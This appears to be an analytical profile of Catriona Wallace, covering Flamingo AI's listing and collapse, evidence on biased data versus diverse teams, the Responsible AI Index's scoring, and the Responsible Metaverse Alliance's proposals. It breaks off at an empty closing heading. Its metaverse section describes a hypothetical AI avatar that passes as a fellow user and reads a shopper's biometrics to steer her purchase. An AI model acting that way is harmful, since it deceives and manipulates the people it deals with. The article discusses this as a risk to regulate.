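# Catriona Wallace on responsible AI and the Responsible Metaverse Alliance

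## Wallace's career, Flamingo AI and the argument for diverse AI teams

Catriona Wallace is an Australian entrepreneur, investor and public speaker who focuses mainly on responsible AI, which means designing, deploying and overseeing AI systems so that they are fair, safe, explainable and accountable. Wallace founded the chatbot company Flamingo AI, the consultancy Ethical AI Advisory (2020) and the Responsible Metaverse Alliance (2022), co-wrote the book *Checkmate Humanity*, and has appeared on Australian television as an investor on *Shark Tank*. Wallace identifies as non-binary, but press coverage from the Flamingo years describes a female chief executive, which matters for some claims about the company.

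Wallace joined the New South Wales police in 1985, at 19, and left about four years later. In a 2021 profile in The Brilliant, Wallace recalled finding the force "pretty dysfunctional" and wondering whether technology could improve it. That question led to a degree, and eventually to a doctorate at the University of New South Wales, titled *Computer technology as a substitute for leadership: an empirical investigation*.

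The thesis examined when technology replaces, enhances or detracts from the effect of a human leader. The question comes from a 1978 theory by Steven Kerr and John Jermier, who argued that features of a job, such as well-trained staff or fixed procedures, can make a boss's guidance redundant or block it. Wallace treated computers as another such feature. In *Do We Have Unconscious Bias in AI?* (2019), a question-and-answer piece from the speakers' agency Speakers Corner, Wallace described building a statistical model of when machines lead better than people do. Neither interview gives the result. The university's repository dates the thesis to 2004, while The Brilliant puts the completion of the doctorate in 2007, before Wallace started companies. The earlier date fits better, since in 2005 Wallace co-founded Fifth Quadrant, a customer experience firm that later ran surveys on responsible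 AI.

### What Flamingo sold

Flamingo began with the complaint that insurance and loans are so complicated that most people give up partway through buying them online. Wallace told Business News Australia (2016) that only about one to three per cent of visitors to financial companies' sites bought anything. Flamingo's answer was an assistant called Rosie, which combined web chat, a guided workflow (a fixed sequence of forms and choices) and machine learning.

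Cre8tek's *Agreement to Acquire Software Company Flamingo Customer Experience Inc* (2016), an announcement to the stock exchange, gives the fullest description of the product. A bank or insurer sent the customer a link. The customer then worked through a quotation, adjusting the product within limits the company had set. An employee or an automated assistant answered questions in a chat window and guided the customer through to payment. The software analysed every question, keystroke and chat message so that it could handle more of the next conversation and the client would need fewer employees. Cre8tek told investors that clients had seen "materially increased conversion" but gave no figure, so outsiders could not judge whether Rosie worked.

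Wallace has given both 2013 and 2014 as the year Flamingo was founded. The Speakers Corner interview gives 2014, while Qantas' *How Dr Catriona Wallace Is Is Pushing Australia in the Right Direction*, a career interview in the airline's magazine, gives 2013. Cathie Reid, who invested in the company and later chaired it, remembers Wallace first pitching the idea at a conference in a rainforest in late 2013 in *Why it’s the right time to say farewell to the Flamingo flock*. Cre8tek dated Flamingo's entry into the market to mid-2014, with National Australia Bank as the pilot customer. Either year is defensible if the event is specified, since Wallace had the idea in 2013 and a product on trial in 2014.

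After the pilot, Wallace moved the commercial side to New York and kept the developers in Sydney. By mid-2016 the company's customers included several business lines of Nationwide, a large American insurer, along with Prime Financial, Quay Credit Union and a newspaper, the NY Daily Gazette.

### The listing

Flamingo joined the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) through a back-door listing, in which a private business gets onto the exchange by selling itself to a company already listed there. The buyer was Cre8tek, which was called Marion Energy until January 2016, when it took over a small software business and changed its name, according to Business News. The ASX suspended trading in Cre8tek's shares and made it meet the requirements for a new listing, a process Wallace described to SmartCompany as "exceptionally rigorous".

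SmartCompany put the merged company's market value at A$24 million. Cre8tek would have about 514 million shares after issuing shares to Flamingo's owners and the deal's facilitators, and it offered 75 million more at 4 cents each to raise A$3 million. At that price, the total of roughly 589 million shares was worth A$23.6 million. The valuation was based on the company's prospects, and the contract set revenue targets. Flamingo's owners would receive a further block of shares if annual revenue reached A$13 million within three years of completion, and another if it reached A$28 million. Wallace told Business News Australia that the company had "more pipeline than we know how to handle now".

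The sale closed on 3 November 2016, with Wallace as chief executive and Reid as chair. It gave rise to the claim, still found in Wallace's biographies, that Flamingo was the second woman-led company ever to list on the ASX. The wording varies. Reid wrote of the "second ever female CEO/female Chair combo", and The CEO Magazine also specified "CEO and Chair". Business News Australia said Cre8tek would be only the second "top 500" listed company with women in both posts, which is hard to reconcile with a value of A$24 million. The Brilliant referred only to the second woman-led business to be listed.

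The claim is worth repeating only in the version where women held both posts. The looser version, that a woman was in charge, is misleading about Australian business, because Gail Kelly had run Westpac, one of the largest companies on the exchange, from 2008 to 2015. The narrower claim is plausible, but it comes from Wallace and Reid themselves, and none of these accounts names the company that came first or cites a count. Wallace and Reid held the two posts together for less than two years. Reid left the board in June 2018, and John Murray became chair that October.

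### Losses and a change of chief executive

Investors were enthusiastic about the company in the second half of 2017, when it changed its name from Cre8tek to Flamingo AI and raised more than A$15 million. Its share price of 8.5 cents gave it a market value of about A$96 million, according to Business News Australia's *Last dance for Flamingo AI with all assets to be sold* (2020). Its revenue in that half-year was A$242,385.

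Flamingo AI struggled to turn trials into sales. By July 2018 ten prospective customers were testing the technology. Then the financial company AMP and the American insurer Liberty Mutual, both of which had paid for trials, declined to buy the full product. Stockhead's *Flamingo AI is grounded as potential clients pull out and shares dive* reported that the shares fell as much as 34 per cent in a day, to 2.3 cents. AMP had signed up in late 2016, started its trial in October 2017 and declined in 2018. This suggests how slowly large financial firms buy software and how much a small supplier can spend while it waits.

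Flamingo Ai's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) has the figures for the two years around that setback.

| | Year to June 2018 | Year to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A$526,758 | A$769,683 |
| Other income | A$1,673,809 | A$1,342,463 |
| Loss after tax | A$8,212,374 | A$7,041,777 |
| Cash at year end | A$11,403,297 | A$5,018,109 |
| Full-time staff | 42 | 21 |

Revenue rose by almost half in the second year, but the company still lost about nine dollars for every dollar it earned. That year it received A$565,801 in cash from customers and about four times as much, A$2,241,395, from the government's tax offset for research and development. Accumulated losses had reached A$31.1 million. The accounts included a warning of a "material uncertainty" about whether the company could stay in business, which depended on raising new money. Revenue in 2019 was about six per cent of the lower of the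 two targets for the extra shares.

In February 2019 Wallace announced a plan to step down as chief executive. According to Insurance News' *CEO to switch roles as Flamingo rings changes*, Wallace would become chief revenue officer once the company found a successor. Olivier Cauderlier, whom the company had hired as chief operating officer, became chief executive on 11 July 2019. Wallace signed the 2019 directors' report as an executive director and was still on the board during the sale a year later, so Business News Australia was mistaken in reporting that Wallace had also announced a departure from the board.

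Flamingo Ai changed its product when it changed its chief executive. It told shareholders that assistants for customers had long sales cycles and "significant competition", and it switched to software that helps a client's own staff find correct answers in company documents. HSBC Australia and Nationwide signed contracts. In the September quarter of 2019, the company secured a paid trial with the American insurer Church Mutual and received A$299,000 in cash from customers. It was the best quarter in a year, but operations still used A$1.276 million more than they brought in, according to Flamingo Ai's *Quarterly Update and Appendix 4C Quarterly Cash Flow* (2019). By January 2020 the company had also won an Australian patent for its question-answering method. The Market Online reported that the shares fell 25 per cent, to 0.2 cents, on the day of that update.

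### The sale, and the word "exit"

When trading stopped in May 2020, Flamingo's shares were at a tenth of a cent, which valued the company at A$1.1 million. That was less than the A$1.8 million it had in the bank, presumably because investors expected it to keep spending its cash.

Business News Australia called the first deal a "fire sale". Rymamay Investments, the trustee of an investment trust, would take everything for a nominal A$100, plus about A$200,000 of accrued staff entitlements and a one-fifth share of any government research rebate. The two sides could not agree on final terms. Business News Australia's *Flamingo AI may fold as fire sale falls through* (2020) quoted the company as saying it would discontinue the business from 31 July and keep looking for a buyer.

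Flamingo found a buyer in BDNM Investments, a company incorporated only on 26 June. BDNM agreed to pay A$500,000 in cash for two subsidiaries, according to Insurance News' *Flamingo agrees sale to BDNM*. The Market Online reported that A$100,000 of this would be held in reserve for a year against warranty claims, and that the staff had already left. The deal needed approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board and from shareholders, who were expected to vote in October. Later events are consistent with the sale having gone through. The listed company changed its name to Fargo Enterprises in 2020 and announced a reverse takeover by a diamond explorer in 2021, according to Business News' *Fargo Enterprises*. It now trades as a mineral company, Odessa Minerals, whose *Annual Report 30 June 2022* (2022) gives the Fargo name in brackets on its cover.

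Wallace's later biographies reduce all this to the word "exited". ADAPT's *Dr. Catriona Wallace* says the company "exited to BDMN Investments in 2020" (misspelling BDNM), and SXSW Sydney's *Catriona Wallace* says it "exited in 2020". The word is accurate in the start-up sense of any sale that lets the owners out, but most readers will take it to mean that the founder built something valuable and profited from selling it. Here the buyer paid a listed company whose shareholders had put in A$34.9 million. Wallace held 155 million shares in August 2019, which would have been worth about A$13.2 million at 8.5 cents each and about A$310,000 at the 0.2 cents of the BDNM deal.

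Wallace has spoken about Flamingo more frankly than the biographies do, telling Qantas that the company was "highly successful until it wasn't" and spent its last couple of years "failing on the ASX". The interview gives two causes, the pandemic, which stopped travel to America, and competition from Google and Amazon, which released the same product for free. Flamingo's own complaint about competition lends some support to the latter. The pandemic explains very little, since AMP and Liberty Mutual had turned the product down in 2018 and the shares had fallen to 0.2 cents before any borders closed. "Highly successful" is also generous, since Flamingo succeeded with investors for about a year and its annual revenue in the years on record never reached A$1 million.

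### Biased data and diverse teams

While running Flamingo, Wallace became a regular commentator on bias in AI. The Australian Financial Review profiled Wallace in January 2019 under a headline about "making bots less sexist", and *Ethics, diversity key as AI takes hold*, an interview on Westpac's news site that July, set out the argument more fully. Wallace argued that much machine learning is supervised, meaning that people teach the machine with labelled examples, and that it picks up their conscious and unconscious assumptions. About 90 per cent of the people writing the code are male, and typically young, according to Wallace, and the data already reflects an unequal society. Wallace said that 90 per cent of the results in an image search for the best chief executives will be white men. Wallace therefore wanted companies to clean their data and put women and minorities on the teams that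 build AI. Where women engineers are not available, Wallace would bring in other people from under-represented groups.

Wallace's statistics are open to some doubt. She gives 90 per cent as the share of coders who are male, the share of white men in the image search, and the share of automated jobs that women and minorities would lose, with no source for the first two. According to a teaser in Women's Agenda's *Catriona Wallace*, women make up 22 per cent of AI professionals and their share of technical roles may be much lower, so a figure near 90 per cent for men who write code is possible. Another of her favourite statistics, that 85 per cent of AI projects would produce erroneous outcomes, is a forecast by the research firm Gartner rather than a measurement. In the Qantas interview, 85 per cent is instead the share of AI companies that fail.

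Wallace's argument makes two claims that need separate tests, that biased data produces biased systems and that more diverse teams produce less biased systems. In the Speakers Corner interview, she distinguished "bias in coding" from "bias in data", but then treated them as a single problem with a single cause, who builds the systems.

Evidence for the first claim is strong. Wallace told The CEO Magazine of machines "choosing males above females for recruitment", which fits an Amazon tool that Reuters reported on in October 2018. Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". That case alone can't show whether the data or the engineers were at fault. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua, Deng and colleagues, reports an experiment on this question. About 400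 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The experiment randomly varied the quality of the engineers' training data, their incentives, and whether they got a reminder about bias or technical advice on it. It then compared 8.2 million predictions with the real scores of about 20,000 people. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions.

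Research on language models partly supports this. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), found that images, videos and text from the internet present women as younger than men in the same occupations, although American census data shows no systematic age gap. ChatGPT reproduced the distortion. It gave women less experience when it wrote résumés, and it rated older men most highly when it scored them. But Rozado, in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2025), gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and all of the models tended to choose the woman across 70 professions. If models only reproduced past hiring patterns, they should have favoured the man. A likely explanation is that developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial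 training and can overcorrect. So the choices of the people who build a system matter as well as its data, which gives Wallace's argument some support.

It is not enough to establish the second claim. Cowgill and colleagues also compared the engineers with one another, and found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This counts directly against the idea that male programmers write their prejudices into software and that women would not. The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, so averaging predictions across groups made the predictions more accurate. On this evidence, a mixed team is useful because its members make different errors, but it would have to combine their work to benefit.

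The experiment is a limited test of Wallace's argument because each engineer worked alone, on a problem chosen by someone else and with data they were given. Teams also decide what to build, which data to collect and which complaints to take seriously. I think it's plausible, as a matter of common sense, that a more diverse team would make those decisions better, but this is a different claim from the one about coders, and neither Wallace's interviews nor the experiment tests it.

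Flamingo would have been a natural place to test the argument for diverse AI teams. Wallace called diversity and inclusion its founding principle and sought out autistic recruits, once with a job advertisement addressed to people who had spent their teens locked in their rooms with a computer. The company also took part in early work on Australia's national AI ethics principles. Rosie learned from real conversations between employees and customers, the kind of data Wallace was warning about. The highlights in Flamingo AI's 2019 report include two security accreditations but no audit for bias.

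Wallace's most direct attempt to change who builds technology companies came earlier, with The Ventura, a co-working space Wallace founded and ran in Sydney in 2014 and 2015. It was for businesses that were under three years old, earned less than A$1 million and had a woman as founder, co-founder or chief executive. Wallace told Qantas that it gave women some reprieve from a "very masculine-oriented system". In one example from Wallace's own career, an investment group offered Flamingo A$1 million if Wallace, its chief executive, would take out a nose ring, and Wallace bought a bigger one instead.

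## Ethical AI Advisory and the Responsible AI Index

In April 2020, a month before trading in Flamingo's shares stopped, Wallace launched Ethical AI Advisory, a consultancy in Sydney. It sold advice to large companies, which had also been the customers for Flamingo's software. In its launch announcement, Ethical AI Advisory (2020) offered boards, chief executives and their teams help with frameworks and toolkits for ethical AI, along with education, coaching and mentoring. It also promised to make clients more aware of gaps in their data on diversity and inclusion, which Wallace had argued about during her years at Flamingo.

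Ethical AI Advisory's pitch to companies was that AI exposed them to serious risks and that there were few laws on how to handle those risks. Wallace cited the Apple Card, which critics said gave men far more credit than women on the same income. New York's financial regulator later investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The consultancy called itself "first of its kind", which is hard to check. Gradient Institute, a non-profit in the same field, had existed since 2018, and Ethical AI Advisory later joined it.

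### The ethics principles and the pilot

Clients who wanted a framework could start with the government's. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) set out eight voluntary principles:

- **Human, societal and environmental wellbeing:** AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment.
- **Human-centred values:** they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
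- **Fairness:** they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- **Privacy protection and security:** they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
- **Reliability and safety:** they should do what their makers intended them to do.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an AI system is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
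- **Contestability:** people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it.
- **Accountability:** the people responsible for a system should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The government had published a discussion paper in April 2019 and received 130 written responses. According to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*, most respondents liked the idea of principles but wanted practical guidance on applying them. The minister for industry, Karen Andrews, then announced a pilot to test the principles. The five companies that signed up, which Andrews named in *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, were National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI, which was much smaller than the others.

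Ethical AI Advisory's announcement also credited Wallace with working closely with Andrews and the Human Rights Commissioner, Ed Santow, to develop the guidelines. The minister's list confirms that Flamingo took part in the pilot, but the claim that Wallace helped develop the guidelines comes from her own firm. During the pilot, Wallace criticised voluntary guidelines, telling a business audience that they "don't have any teeth yet", as Gillezeau reported in *Why Australia is falling behind on artificial intelligence*.

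CEDA's *AI Principles to Practice* (2022), a report from an Australian economic think tank, lists three difficulties from the pilot: making sure that AI bought from a supplier meets the principles, training staff, and measuring something like fairness, which depends on a value judgement. CEDA heard about similar problems in workshops with its members in late 2021 and early 2022, which Wallace and other experts introduced. Of the participants, 88 per cent called trust and consumer confidence in AI a high priority for the future, while 12 per cent said it was a priority now.

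The eight principles are now largely of historical interest. In October 2025 the government published its Guidance for AI Adoption, with six recommended practices, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources now describes the principles in the past tense.

### Joining Gradient Institute

Ethical AI Advisory operated as a separate business for about eighteen months before joining Gradient Institute in October 2021. The two organisations had already been partners for a year. The insurer IAG had helped create Gradient Institute and still sponsored it. In *Welcome to the Ethical AI Advisory team*, the institute explained that it had handled the technical side of responsible AI while Wallace's team handled organisation and governance. Wallace joined the board and became chief relationship officer, an executive post. The combined organisation could now sell training, assessment and advice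 to everyone from a client's engineers to its directors.

One of their joint projects was the Responsible AI Index, a survey that scores Australian organisations on their responsible AI practices. Wallace came up with the concept and developed it with Fifth Quadrant, the research firm Wallace had co-founded. The index has continued for years since the consultancy ended.

### How answers become a score

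Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) gives the clearest account of the method. The company recruited 418 people through a specialist online panel and gave them a 15-minute survey in April and May 2025. Each person answered for a different organisation that had at least 20 employees and was using or introducing AI, and had significant influence over its AI strategy. The survey excludes organisations that were not using or introducing AI, and businesses with fewer than 20 staff, which make up most Australian businesses.

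Respondents went through 45 practices, such as keeping documentation of how a system was built, or giving the public some recourse when a system harms them. A practice already in place earns two points, a planned one earns one, and anything else earns nothing. The practices fall into five dimensions of unequal length, and Fifth Quadrant rescales each to a maximum of 20:

dimension score = 20 × points earned ÷ (2 × number of practices in the dimension)

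The five scores add up to a total out of 100. A hypothetical insurer might have 15 of the practices in place and plan another 16.

| Dimension | Practices | In place | Planned | Points | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | 13 | 4 | 5 | 13 of 26 | 10.0 |
| Safety and resilience | 11 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 22 | 9.1 |
| Fairness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 of 14 | 10.0 |
| Transparency | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 of 16 | 12.5 |
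| Explainability and contestability | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 of 12 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **45** | **15** | **16** | | **51.6** |

Fifth Quadrant sorts total scores into four maturity levels: Emerging (0 to 24), Developing (25 to 49), Implementing (50 to 69) and Leading (70 to 100). The insurer is therefore at the second-highest level, Implementing, with a third of the practices in place. Without credit for its plans, it would score 34 and drop to Developing.

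The scoring gives generous credit for plans. An organisation that had done nothing but planned to do everything would score exactly 50 and join the group that Fifth Quadrant describes as "actively implementing responsible AI with solid frameworks". Members of that group have 18 or 19 practices in place on average, so this extreme case must be rare. Still, reporting a plan takes no effort. As a side effect, the rescaling also makes a practice under explainability worth more than twice as much as one under accountability, because explainability has fewer practices.

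### Results since 2021

| Edition | Organisations | Mean score | Share at each level, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | 61.6 | Planning 20%, Initiating 34%, Developing 38%, Maturing 8% |
| 2022 | 439 | 62.1 | Planning 14%, Initiating 46%, Developing 37%, Maturing 3% |
| 2024 | 413 | 44 | Emerging 16%, Developing 48%, Implementing 28%, Leading 8% |
| 2025 | 418 | 43 | Emerging 17%, Developing 48%, Implementing 23%, Leading 12% |
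| 2026 (self-assessments) | nearly 250 | 44 | Emerging 31%, two middle levels 48%, Leading 21% |

The 2022 and 2023 editions of the Responsible AI Index are the same edition, the second. Fifth Quadrant ran the survey in October and November 2022 and put that year in the title, but it released the results in May 2023, and its later reports call it the 2023 edition.

The mean score on the Responsible AI Index fell sharply between 2022 and 2024 because Fifth Quadrant changed what it was measuring, not because responsible AI in Australia collapsed. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022*, three-quarters of the old score came from executives rating their own organisation from 0 to 10 on 16 statements, such as whether its leaders were clearly accountable for its AI. The other quarter was a count of actions taken, from a list of 13, which Fifth Quadrant included to correct for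 people who rated themselves too highly.

A quarter was too little to do that. In 2022 all 13 actions were less common than in 2021, by between one and ten percentage points, but executives' ratings of their own organisations mostly went up and the mean score rose by half a point. Wallace called the results "disappointingly flat" in Fifth Quadrant's *2022 Responsible AI Index* (2023), and pointed to the fall in the top group from 8 per cent (33 organisations) to 3 per cent (15). The decline in all 13 actions suggests the results were worse than flat.

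Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) introduced the new method, which dropped the self-ratings from the score and counted 38 practices. Fifth Quadrant warned readers that most of the data was not comparable with earlier years. It also renamed the levels and reused one of the names, so "Developing" meant the second-highest level in 2022 and has meant the second-lowest since. The 2022 survey closed about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the Index has no comparable scores from before and after the event that put AI into most offices. The 2024 report does show three practices rising by 11 to 13 points since 2022, which suggests some improvement.

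The 2024 and 2025 editions are similar enough to compare, although the list of practices grew from 38 to 45. The mean score fell by one point, but scores vary so widely that a change this small between two samples of about 400 could easily be due to chance. The growth in the Leading group, from 33 organisations to 50, is more likely to be real, but only marginally.

Larger organisations scored higher in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, organisations with at least 1,000 employees averaged 47, while those with 20 to 99 averaged 40. The larger organisations had an average of 16 practices in place, compared with 13, and 21 per cent of them were rated Leading, compared with 9 per cent. The gap in scores had been about five points in 2024. Some of it probably reflects paperwork, since a governance committee makes more sense in a bank than in a firm of 30 people, and Fifth Quadrant suggests that some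 of the practices may suit large organisations better. In older data, the gap reversed within a year. The smallest organisations averaged 58.0 in 2021, nearly five points below the largest, and 64.0 in 2022, about two points above them. The method was the same in both of those years, so a gap of this size deserves some caution until it has lasted a few more years.

### The self-assessments

The first edition came with a self-assessment tool, which IAG, one of its sponsors, announced in 2021, but the trade notice *Responsible AI Index 2025 Released* (2025) described the fourth edition's tool as "Australia's first national" one. The newer tool is an online version of the Index. It gives an organisation its score, a comparison with others of its size and industry, and advice on what to improve, according to *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, a government page for businesses.

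In 2026 the company published results from nearly 250 organisations that had used the tool. Their mean score was 44. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* argues that this is "a fair reading of the national picture" because two samples scored within a point of each other.

That is a weak argument, because the two samples have little in common except the mean. The organisations that assessed themselves were much more likely to be at the bottom level (31 per cent against 17) and at the top (21 per cent against 12), and these differences happened to cancel out. Their weakest dimension was fairness, while the survey's was accountability. More than half had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, against 28 per cent in the survey. These organisations chose to take part, and they may have included both those that had done a lot and wanted to see it confirmed and those that had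 just realised they had done very little.

Only 20 per cent of responding organisations had robust processes to detect when an AI system's performance was drifting or causing unexpected harm after launch, and only 21 per cent offered the public any recourse. Organisations that didn't respond are unlikely to be doing better, since those that did were interested enough to fill in the form.

### How far to trust the numbers

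Nobody checks the survey answers. A chief information officer with 15 minutes to respond may not know whether the legal team assessed a vendor's claims, and has some reason to guess yes. If respondents exaggerate, the true scores are lower than the published ones, which would strengthen Fifth Quadrant's gloomy conclusion.

The index's best-known finding is that organisations rate their responsible AI practices more highly than their own answers justify. The second edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022*, reported that on average 82 per cent of executives agreed with statements that their AI followed the ethics principles, while 24 per cent had taken the matching actions. In 2024 the figures were 78 and 29 per cent. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, quoted the 82 per cent figure in *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023), which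 introduced a guide that Gradient Institute had written.

The direction of this finding is credible, but its size depends too much on which action Fifth Quadrant compares with each statement. In 2022 it compared the claim to comply with privacy and security regulations with having "hired technical consultants or professionals", though a company can obey privacy law without hiring a consultant. In 2025 it compared the 58 per cent who were highly confident about human control of their AI with the 23 per cent who had specific oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems, a gap of 35 points. The gap would have been 21 points if it had used the 37 per cent in the same survey who had mechanisms for people to intervene in critical AI decisions. The self-assessments also complicate the finding, because those organisations rated their own ability at 5.9 out of 10, compared with the 7.4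 that the survey's respondents had given themselves, and Fifth Quadrant concluded that they were not overstating their progress.

Claims about what responsible AI does for a business have weaker support. Wallace said in the 2023 release that "we know that responsible AI gives you a significant competitive advantage", but the survey had found only that 36 per cent of executives thought so. Wallace also argued that responsible AI "starts at the top", since organisations whose chief executive ran AI strategy scored 66 and the others 61. But the score at that time included executives' ratings of their own leadership, so part of the difference came from how the score was calculated.

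Some of the organisations behind the Index could benefit commercially if it found a large gap between confidence and practice. Wallace and Fifth Quadrant jointly own the Index. Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute, which launched it, both sold help with responsible AI, and IAG sponsored both the Index and the institute. When the first edition found that fewer than one organisation in ten was mature, Gradient's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, recommended training for engineers, executives and boards, which Gradient provided. Fifth Quadrant's 2026 article also ends by inviting readers to explore the company's responsible AI work.

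None of this makes the results wrong. Fifth Quadrant publishes more than it has to, including its questions, sample sizes and scoring rules, so an outsider can work out that plans alone are worth 50 points. It also dropped a method that overrated respondents in favour of a stricter one. The government's National AI Centre sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions, which makes the Index less dependent on companies with something to sell. But the centre's sponsorship doesn't amount to an audit, and the centre is also a regular client. It commissions a monthly survey of small businesses from Fifth Quadrant, according to its *AI adoption insights*.

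The Index is most convincing about which practices organisations neglect, because those findings don't depend on comparing years or trusting the total score. In 2025, the least common of the 45 practices was checking a vendor's claims about an AI system that the buyer could not inspect. Only 21 per cent of organisations had done this, although about two-thirds used AI from outside suppliers. Buying from suppliers was also one of the difficulties in the government's pilot, and CEDA's members raised it again two years later. Fifth Quadrant could strengthen the evidence for the other figures fairly cheaply by asking a few dozen respondents for the documents and committee minutes that support their answers.

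## The Responsible Metaverse Alliance and rules for virtual worlds

"Metaverse" is a loose name for immersive virtual or augmented worlds that many people share at once and that carry on when a user logs off. Augmented worlds lay computer-generated objects over the user's real surroundings. The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word in *Snow Crash* (1992). It became a business term in October 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta and promised to build a metaverse. In July 2022, Wallace launched the Responsible Metaverse Alliance to press for rules before such worlds became popular.

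The Responsible Metaverse Alliance, which calls itself an "international movement", lists a team of five on its *About Us* page. Wallace is the founder. Sarah Klain, the chief executive, also sits on Interpol's metaverse expert group. Louis Rosenberg, the chief scientist, built an early augmented reality system for the US Air Force in 1992 and supplied most of the Alliance's ideas about manipulation. Pin Lean, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, directs European research. Benjamin Payne, the chief technology officer, is a web developer and professional firefighter.

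The Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *Charter* argues that social media had done serious harm with much weaker means of controlling what people experience, so metaverse companies should have to show that their greater control over users won't put those users at greater risk. The Alliance set out to write best practices for designers, advise on regulating platforms, connect virtual worlds with one another and with physical life, and make them inclusive.

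The charter's main example is Nina Jane Patel, a British woman who was testing Meta's Horizon Venues. Patel reported that within a minute of joining, three or four male avatars harassed her, "virtually gang raped" her avatar and took photos. Meta said it was sorry to hear of it and pointed to its safety tools, which the Alliance criticised for leaving users to protect themselves. Meta then introduced Personal Boundary, which keeps other avatars at a distance. It could presumably have done this before letting anyone in. Safety by design means building such protections into a product from the start. In the charter's other, milder example, a journalist found that a stranger owned the virtual version of his address in a game called Upland and was earning about four cents a month by renting it out.

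### The think tanks

The Alliance worked mainly by holding online discussions with officials and publishing the results. The first discussion, on 5 October 2022, included a New South Wales minister, Australia's eSafety Commissioner (the online safety regulator), the competition regulator, police and New Zealand officials, according to the Alliance's *Initiatives* page. The resulting paper, *Metaverse Policy Think Tank*, suggested prohibiting behavioural and emotional profiling in the metaverse, banning immersive advertising to children and making all promotional content identifiable. It also suggested allowing interactive content to use live biometric or emotional data only for approved health and wellness purposes. Wallace's team wrote the paper, so these proposals aren't necessarily the policy of the agencies that attended. One of the recorded comments warned against overregulating.

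Two sessions on policing followed in 2023. The first paper, the Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *Policing in the Metaverse* (2023), published in June, named five challenges:

- National laws don't cover acts such as trespassing in a virtual world or stealing virtual property.
- Countries lack agreements on who investigates a crime that has no clear location.
- Police don't know the technology well enough.
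- Companies don't design their products with safety and human rights in mind.
- The public doesn't know the risks or where to report a crime.

The second session was about disrupting crime, since prosecutions are slow. The November paper, also called *Policing in the Metaverse* (2023), based its tactics on existing police work, such as the Dutch operation that took over and ran a dark-web drug market. It recommended training officers inside virtual worlds and setting up a group for police forces to share methods.

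### The AI manipulation problem

The Alliance's most substantial work is *The Metaverse and Standards* (2023), a white paper that Wallace led for Standards Australia, the non-government body that develops the country's technical standards. Wallace and Rosenberg wrote it with Kavya Pearlman and Bhanujeet Choudhary of XRSI, an American non-profit that works on safety in virtual reality (VR), with support from the federal industry department. The paper covers dozens of possible topics for standards, from payments to avatars' clothes, but recommends that Australia concentrate on preventing platforms from manipulating their users.

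Rosenberg calls the danger the AI manipulation problem. In this feedback loop, a system tries to influence a particular person, senses how that person reacts, and adjusts its approach before trying again. A thermostat works the same way, but this system controls someone's willingness to buy or believe something. Wallace and Rosenberg admit that people usually call this process a conversation, but they worry that the system would know far more about the user than the user knows about it.

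Suppose a carmaker pays a virtual world platform to sell a family car. The platform's records show that a user called Maya has children and often slows down to look at cars. As she walks down a virtual street, a friendly avatar mentions a weekend trip with the children. Software controls the avatar, but it looks like any other user, and Maya thinks she is chatting with another parent. The avatar praises the size of the boot. Maya's gaze drifts and her pulse stays flat, so the software brings up a crash test instead. Her pupils widen and she asks a question, so it stays on safety. When she frowns at the price, it turns to monthly payments. Within two minutes, the software has found the argument that works best on her.

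### The four immersive rights

Wallace and Rosenberg propose four "immersive rights", each of which would interfere with a different part of this sale.

**Experiential authenticity** is the right to know when an experience is an advertisement. The proposed rule would require promotional objects and virtual spokespeople to look and sound distinct from everything else. Maya would still meet the salesperson, but she would know it was an advertisement and could be sceptical.

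Three rules would protect **emotional privacy**. First, software could not detect emotions from vital signs or from "micro-expressions", which are too brief for people to notice. Second, regulators should consider banning emotional profiles built up over time. Third, they should ban or strictly regulate analyzing people's emotions in real time to persuade them. The first rule would stop the salesperson from using Maya's pulse and pupils to read her emotions, and the third would probably cover her frown as well.

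**Behavioural privacy** concerns records of where a headset's wearer looks and moves. The headset has to track this to draw the scene, but it has no inherent need to keep the data afterwards. Wallace and Rosenberg want policymakers to consider banning platforms from storing the data over time, and to restrict them from linking it to emotional data.

**Human agency** is the broadest of the four rules. It would ban or highly restrict any AI system that "closes the loop" around a user in real time to persuade, coerce or manipulate them. It would apply even if the salesperson had no sensors and adapted only to Maya's words.

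The last two rules have problems that the white paper doesn't resolve. A ban on storing behavioural data would destroy evidence of assaults like the one Patel reported, yet the Alliance says in its policing papers that it wants platforms to help investigators. An exception for short-term safety records would probably fix this. The human agency rule is harder to fix, because it doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary selling. Read broadly, it might cover Rosie, Flamingo's online sales assistant, or an AI coach that helps people stop smoking.

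### How well the premises hold up

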